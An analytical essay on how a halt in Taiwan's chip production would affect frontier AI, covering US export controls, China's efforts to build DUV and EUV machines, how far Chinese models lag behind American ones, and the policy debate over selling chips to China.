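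Existing chips may also be enough to invent transformative AI but not to deploy it widely. A few large data centres could run all the AI researchers a company needs, but putting AI to work in most offices, factories and hospitals would take far more processors. By definition, AI is not transformative until it changes the economy. A halt after the decisive research could barely delay frontier AI but delay its wider effects by years.

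## Where frontier AI could be built without Taiwan's chips

A halt in Taiwanese chipmaking would slow AI everywhere, but some countries would lose more than others. China is the closest test of whether frontier AI can be built without Taiwan's chips, because the United States and its allies have been cutting off its access to EUV machines, TSMC and the best AI chips since 2019. Its best models were still only about three to eight months behind American ones in 2026. But China is an imperfect test, because its companies have kept using many chips that TSMC made.

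### Seven years of restrictions

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The United States moves to block sales of ASML's EUV machines to China |
| 2020 | The United States stops TSMC from making chips for Huawei, its second-largest customer |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| 2023–24 | The United States bans the weaker chips Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits; the Netherlands requires licences for most of ASML's immersion DUV machines |
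| December 2024 | The United States restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| April–July 2025 | The Trump administration drops the AI Diffusion Rule; it also stops sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then agrees to allow them |
| January 2026 | The United States moves to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200 |
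| November 2026 | The United States restricts renting AI chips to Chinese companies and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Export policy on chipmaking machines has been fairly consistent. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). Policy on chips has shifted back and forth, partly because American companies want to sell them and partly because officials disagree about whether sales help or harm the United States.

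For years the rules also left a large gap. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an Nvidia processor could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its main parts:

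- Suppliers need a licence for AI chips, anywhere in the world, if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China.
- Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because American officials think chips leak to China from there. Most sales to American-owned companies in those countries are exempt.
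- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer isn't a restricted AI chip.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for

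990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the threshold is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said it trained its V3 model of 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for China with the same arithmetic speed. That would exceed the limit almost three times over. A company could probably still rent 700 chips in each of several data centres, provided that they aren't linked. This would be enough to run finished models for customers but awkward for training a large one.

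Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the licensing rule came out, and thinks Chinese companies may train their models at home and run them abroad. The rule's effect on Chinese models will not be visible for some months.

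### What China makes without EUV

China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes 7 nm chips with DUV machines it bought from ASML. In December 2025 analysts took apart a Huawei phone and found a processor made with a newer SMIC process. Its transistors were still much less densely packed than those in the 5 nm chips TSMC had started making in volume five years earlier.

Huawei designs China's most important AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes them. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield of the Ascend 910C at about 40%, double the figure a year earlier. The American official in charge of export controls told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. Each does roughly 80% as much arithmetic as an H100, so together they would do as much as about 480,000 H100s.

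Even some of these chips depended on Taiwan. An intermediary ordered about two million dies from TSMC that ended up with Huawei, before TSMC found out in 2024. Each 910C uses two dies, so they could supply about a million processors if they all worked.

Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. Each 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so 600,000 chips need 4.8 million stacks. Huawei stockpiled South Korean memory before the December 2024 ban. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, could produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 chips. Huawei has since announced its own version of HBM, but would still need a manufacturer to mass-produce it.

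China is also trying to replace the DUV machines. By July 2026 it had begun producing its own immersion models for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). The plan is for about five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). (The 130 must count only immersion machines, since ASML sold 279 DUV systems of all types in 2025.) Huawei is paying for several of these projects and pressing SMIC to use the results. But the most advanced Chinese machine contains lenses from Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

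SMIC will depend for years on the ASML machines it already has. It can keep them running for a while without help, but it can't easily add more.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. It fills almost a whole factory floor. The team finished it in early 2025 and had produced EUV light with it by the time of the report, but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government wants working chips by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) summarises the report.

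The team included former ASML engineers, who worked under false names. China had recruited such engineers since 2019 with signing bonuses of up to $700,000. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others through middlemen. The prototype reportedly also contains restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers.

The biggest gap is in the mirrors, which only Zeiss can make to the necessary standard. The light source is also a problem. According to Asia Times, a system from the Harbin Institute of Technology produces about 100 watts, while ASML's produces almost 600. The Harbin system passes an electric current through vaporised tin, a method that is hard to scale up and that engineers normally use to inspect masks. A second team, led by Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light-source technology, fires a solid-state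 laser at tin. This method turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable light, but a commercial machine would need about 5.5%.

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype EUV light source. The company says that 90% of its components are Chinese and that it will be on sale in three to five years. It produces 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that South Korean experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade other governments that their export controls are pointless. He recalled that China announced a home-made DUV machine some years ago, and said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

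If speed rises in proportion to power, these sources would manage:

| Light source | Power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex | 15 W | 7 or 8 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 100 W | 50 |
| ASML's requirement for production | 250 W | 125 |

If its machines could each process 50 wafers an hour with good reliability, China would need about five of them for each gigawatt of modern AI chips it wanted to make in a year. That is a lot, but a government that cares more about supply than cost might accept it. Reliability is probably harder to achieve than that speed.

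ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long this could take. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale six years after its light source passed 10 watts. At the same pace, a 15-watt Chinese source in late 2026 would lead to such phones in about 2032. ASML took 13 years from its first prototypes to those phones, and IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) counts 18 years from ASML's first demonstration in 2001. China should be faster, because it knows which design works and has hired people who built it. But ASML could buy its mirrors from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, while China has to build its own equivalents of those companies too.

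The forecasts of 2030 and "not within ten years" may conflict less than they seem to, because a laboratory could make a few working chips in 2030 and still be years from running hundreds of wafers a day. IO+ notes that a 20% yield might be acceptable for military chips but would ruin a commercial manufacturer. Large-scale Chinese production with EUV therefore looks unlikely before the early 2030s.

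### How far Chinese models lag

Chinese companies have stayed much closer to the frontier in models than in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026 the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score on a combined index matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

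CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found a longer lag in April, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months, and the difference came mostly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a public mathematics contest. On CAISI's own private test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A company can tune its model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private result is probably a better guide to how the models would perform on new work.

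Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared time horizons and found that open models from all countries lagged by 4.4 months.

| Comparison | Behind the frontier by |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
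| Open models' time horizons, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 months |

A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Mozilla's figure is based on closed models having time horizons 1.74 times as long, which is 0.8 doublings, counted at 5.5 months each. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same gap in ability would be a lag of less than three months. All these comparisons also leave out the stronger models that the leading American companies haven't released.

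Some weaknesses don't show up in an average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), by British and American government testers, found Moonshot's previous model significantly worse than the latest frontier models at hacking tasks.

### Why the lag is hard to interpret

Chinese models lag by three to eight months, much less than they would if compute alone determined progress. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. It estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71%. Under the rule that converts lost compute into lost time, having a tenth as much compute should put a developer 14 to 30 months behind.

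Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies have more compute than they officially own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. If the 5% estimate of China's share leaves out smuggled chips, adding them would raise it to about 8%, with a range of 6% to 11%.

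Trade records support the idea that many restricted chips have reached China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, based on SemiAnalysis's data. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, which is within Epoch's range.

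Rented chips add to this, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there are. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know either unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers.

The 71% also overstates what American AI companies use, because the big cloud companies run advertising, search and other customers' software on many of their chips. The gap between Moonshot and OpenAI may be larger or smaller than the gap between their countries.

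Chinese companies can also learn from the leaders by reading published research and by seeing that an idea works in a rival's product before they spend compute on it. American companies also accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The dispute intensified in autumn 2026, when no major new Chinese model appeared for two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences. Some people took this as proof that Chinese progress depended on copying.

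Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, calls it the clearest counterexample to the copying theory. Moonshot says the gains in its earlier K3 came from its own changes to the model's design and training, including a new way of mixing information across a text and a new training procedure. Nobody could extract either of these from another model's answers. This shows that Moonshot does original work, but not how much K3.1 Pro also draws on American models, whose answers the company could have collected before the defences improved.

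China's short lag behind American companies shows how cheaply a follower can keep up while others pay for the expensive experiments. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would remove many of the advantages of following, because American companies would make fewer discoveries for anyone to copy if they lost most of their new chips. No frontier model is yet publicly known to have been developed entirely on SMIC-made chips, with Chinese memory and without foreign data centres.

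### Who would hold the computing power

At first, who could build frontier AI would depend on the existing stock of chips. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. In a crisis, a chip's owner would be a better guide than its location to who could use it, but only if the host country cooperated. An American company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, needs Malaysian electricity.

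We can illustrate how the balance might change by setting the stock of chips at the start of a halt at 100 and assuming that American companies own 75, China 8 (including smuggled chips) and everyone else 17. Before the halt, factories were adding about 92 a year.

Outside China, perhaps a tenth of that output would survive at first. The United States would have TSMC's fab in Arizona and Intel's fabs. South Korea would have Samsung's fabs and two of the three makers of HBM, Samsung and SK Hynix, so it would probably matter more than the United States in the first year. Both companies depend on American equipment, which gives Washington influence over where their chips go. But both own large memory factories in China, which gives Beijing influence too.

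China's output is smaller. If the stock grew 2.5-fold during 2026 from 15 million H100-equivalents, Huawei's planned 480,000 would be about 1.3% of it. Counting smaller Chinese designers too, 2% a year is a generous starting estimate for China.

The table shows where this could lead after five years. In the fast recovery, output outside China is 10%, 30%, 60%, 100% and 100% of its old level in successive years. In the slow recovery, it is 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The figures are illustrative and don't account for chips wearing out.

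| Recovery outside China | Growth of Chinese output | China's share of all compute after five years | China's share of new compute in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% a year | 9% | 10% |
| Fast | Doubles every year | 16% | 26% |
| Slow | 50% a year | 15% | 18% |
| Slow | Doubles every year | 26% | 41% |

China gains in all four cases, but even in the last, the rest of the world would have almost three times as much compute. China's share of new compute matters more for later years. With that share at 41% and its output still doubling, China would be ahead in annual output within a year or two unless recovery elsewhere sped up.

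Doubling output every year would be difficult without EUV. At that rate, Chinese factories would be making 32 units by the fifth year, the equivalent of about 12 million H100s. With two large dies per processor and a 40% yield, that would take roughly a million 7 nm wafers a year and far more HBM than CXMT can make now. Better yields and designs would mean fewer wafers. If output tripled every year instead, China would end up making more than the whole world did before the halt, which is hardly possible with the DUV machines it has.

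*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives reasons to expect the United States to keep its lead. China would also lose its supply of new Nvidia chips. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down harder on smuggling. If each side disabled the other's fabs, for example with cyberattacks, the United States would be ahead because it has far more chips already installed.

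SMIC also depends on foreign suppliers, which the forum post doesn't discuss. Its DUV machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, and many of its chemicals come from Japan. A government that had just fought China over Taiwan might get both countries to cut off parts, servicing and materials. Chinese output could then fall in the first years instead of doubling.

China could gain for several other reasons:

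- Its fabs are on its own territory, and the post's writer thinks it would be hard to stop them without bombing them.
- It has spent years preparing to work without foreign suppliers, while American companies have built their plans around TSMC.
- It might acquire some of TSMC's technology, though probably few of its engineers.
- It could use Taiwan's surviving fabs in a negotiation. A blockade might end in a settlement that loosened export controls or gave China access to technology from TSMC or ASML.

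The last of these is the most serious, because it doesn't require China to make anything itself. If Chinese companies could order from TSMC again, they would no longer be limited by SMIC's yields or CXMT's memory. An American government that saw AI chips mainly as a product to export might not think it was giving up much by allowing those orders.

Whether the United States or China gains from a halt in Taiwan's chip supply depends a lot on how it happens. If an invasion destroyed the fabs, American companies would probably stay ahead for at least several years because of the chips they already had. If a blockade ended in a deal, China could come out with better access to chips than it has now.

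### Whether to keep China dependent

In Stratechery, Ben Thompson argues that cutting China off from TSMC makes a Chinese attack on its fabs more likely. China could destroy the fabs with missiles, without invading, but as long as Chinese companies need them, it would be destroying its own supply. If only the United States could build AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy the source of the chips. Thompson would therefore let Nvidia sell to China and even let Huawei order from TSMC directly, but he would still ban sales of chipmaking equipment so that China couldn't replace TSMC.

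Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the plan to sell H200s to China "a big mistake" in January 2026 and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He thinks selling the chips is dangerous because of what China could do with AI trained on them.

Both arguments get stronger if AI turns out to be decisive in a war. China would gain more from the chips and would have more reason to stop the United States from being the only country to have them. So believing that AI will be very powerful doesn't settle which argument is right.

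Thompson's argument depends on chips mattering significantly in China's decisions about Taiwan, and they may not. China claimed the island long before TSMC existed, and a leader who would accept a war with the United States might also accept a shortage of processors. But chips could have some effect without being the main consideration, because the harm to its own technology companies could sway a government that is close to undecided.

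China also has to be willing to stay dependent. In 2025 it discouraged its companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington had agreed to sell. A person familiar with the EUV project told Reuters that China wants the United States "100% kicked out" of its supply chains. Selling chips might slow China's progress by taking some customers from Huawei, but the government is paying for the EUV work for strategic reasons and would probably continue either way. If that work succeeds in the 2030s, the restraint Thompson hopes for would weaken.

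Amodei's argument depends on how much difference the chips would make. If China has about two million H100-equivalents, it would have to buy two million H200s to double its compute, since an H200 is roughly an H100 with more and faster memory. Doubling would be worth four to nine months of progress, about as long as China's present lag, but catching up would be harder than that suggests because a follower that has caught up has nobody left to learn from. The extra chips would do more to help China run AI widely in its economy and armed forces, where a leader's discoveries can't make up for missing processors.

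American policy at the end of 2026 follows neither of them. The United States has moved to sell China some chips, as Thompson wants, while making it harder for Chinese companies to rent better ones and keeping Huawei barred from TSMC. Chinese companies still depend on Taiwan for part of their computing power, but they have good reason to think Washington could cut it off.
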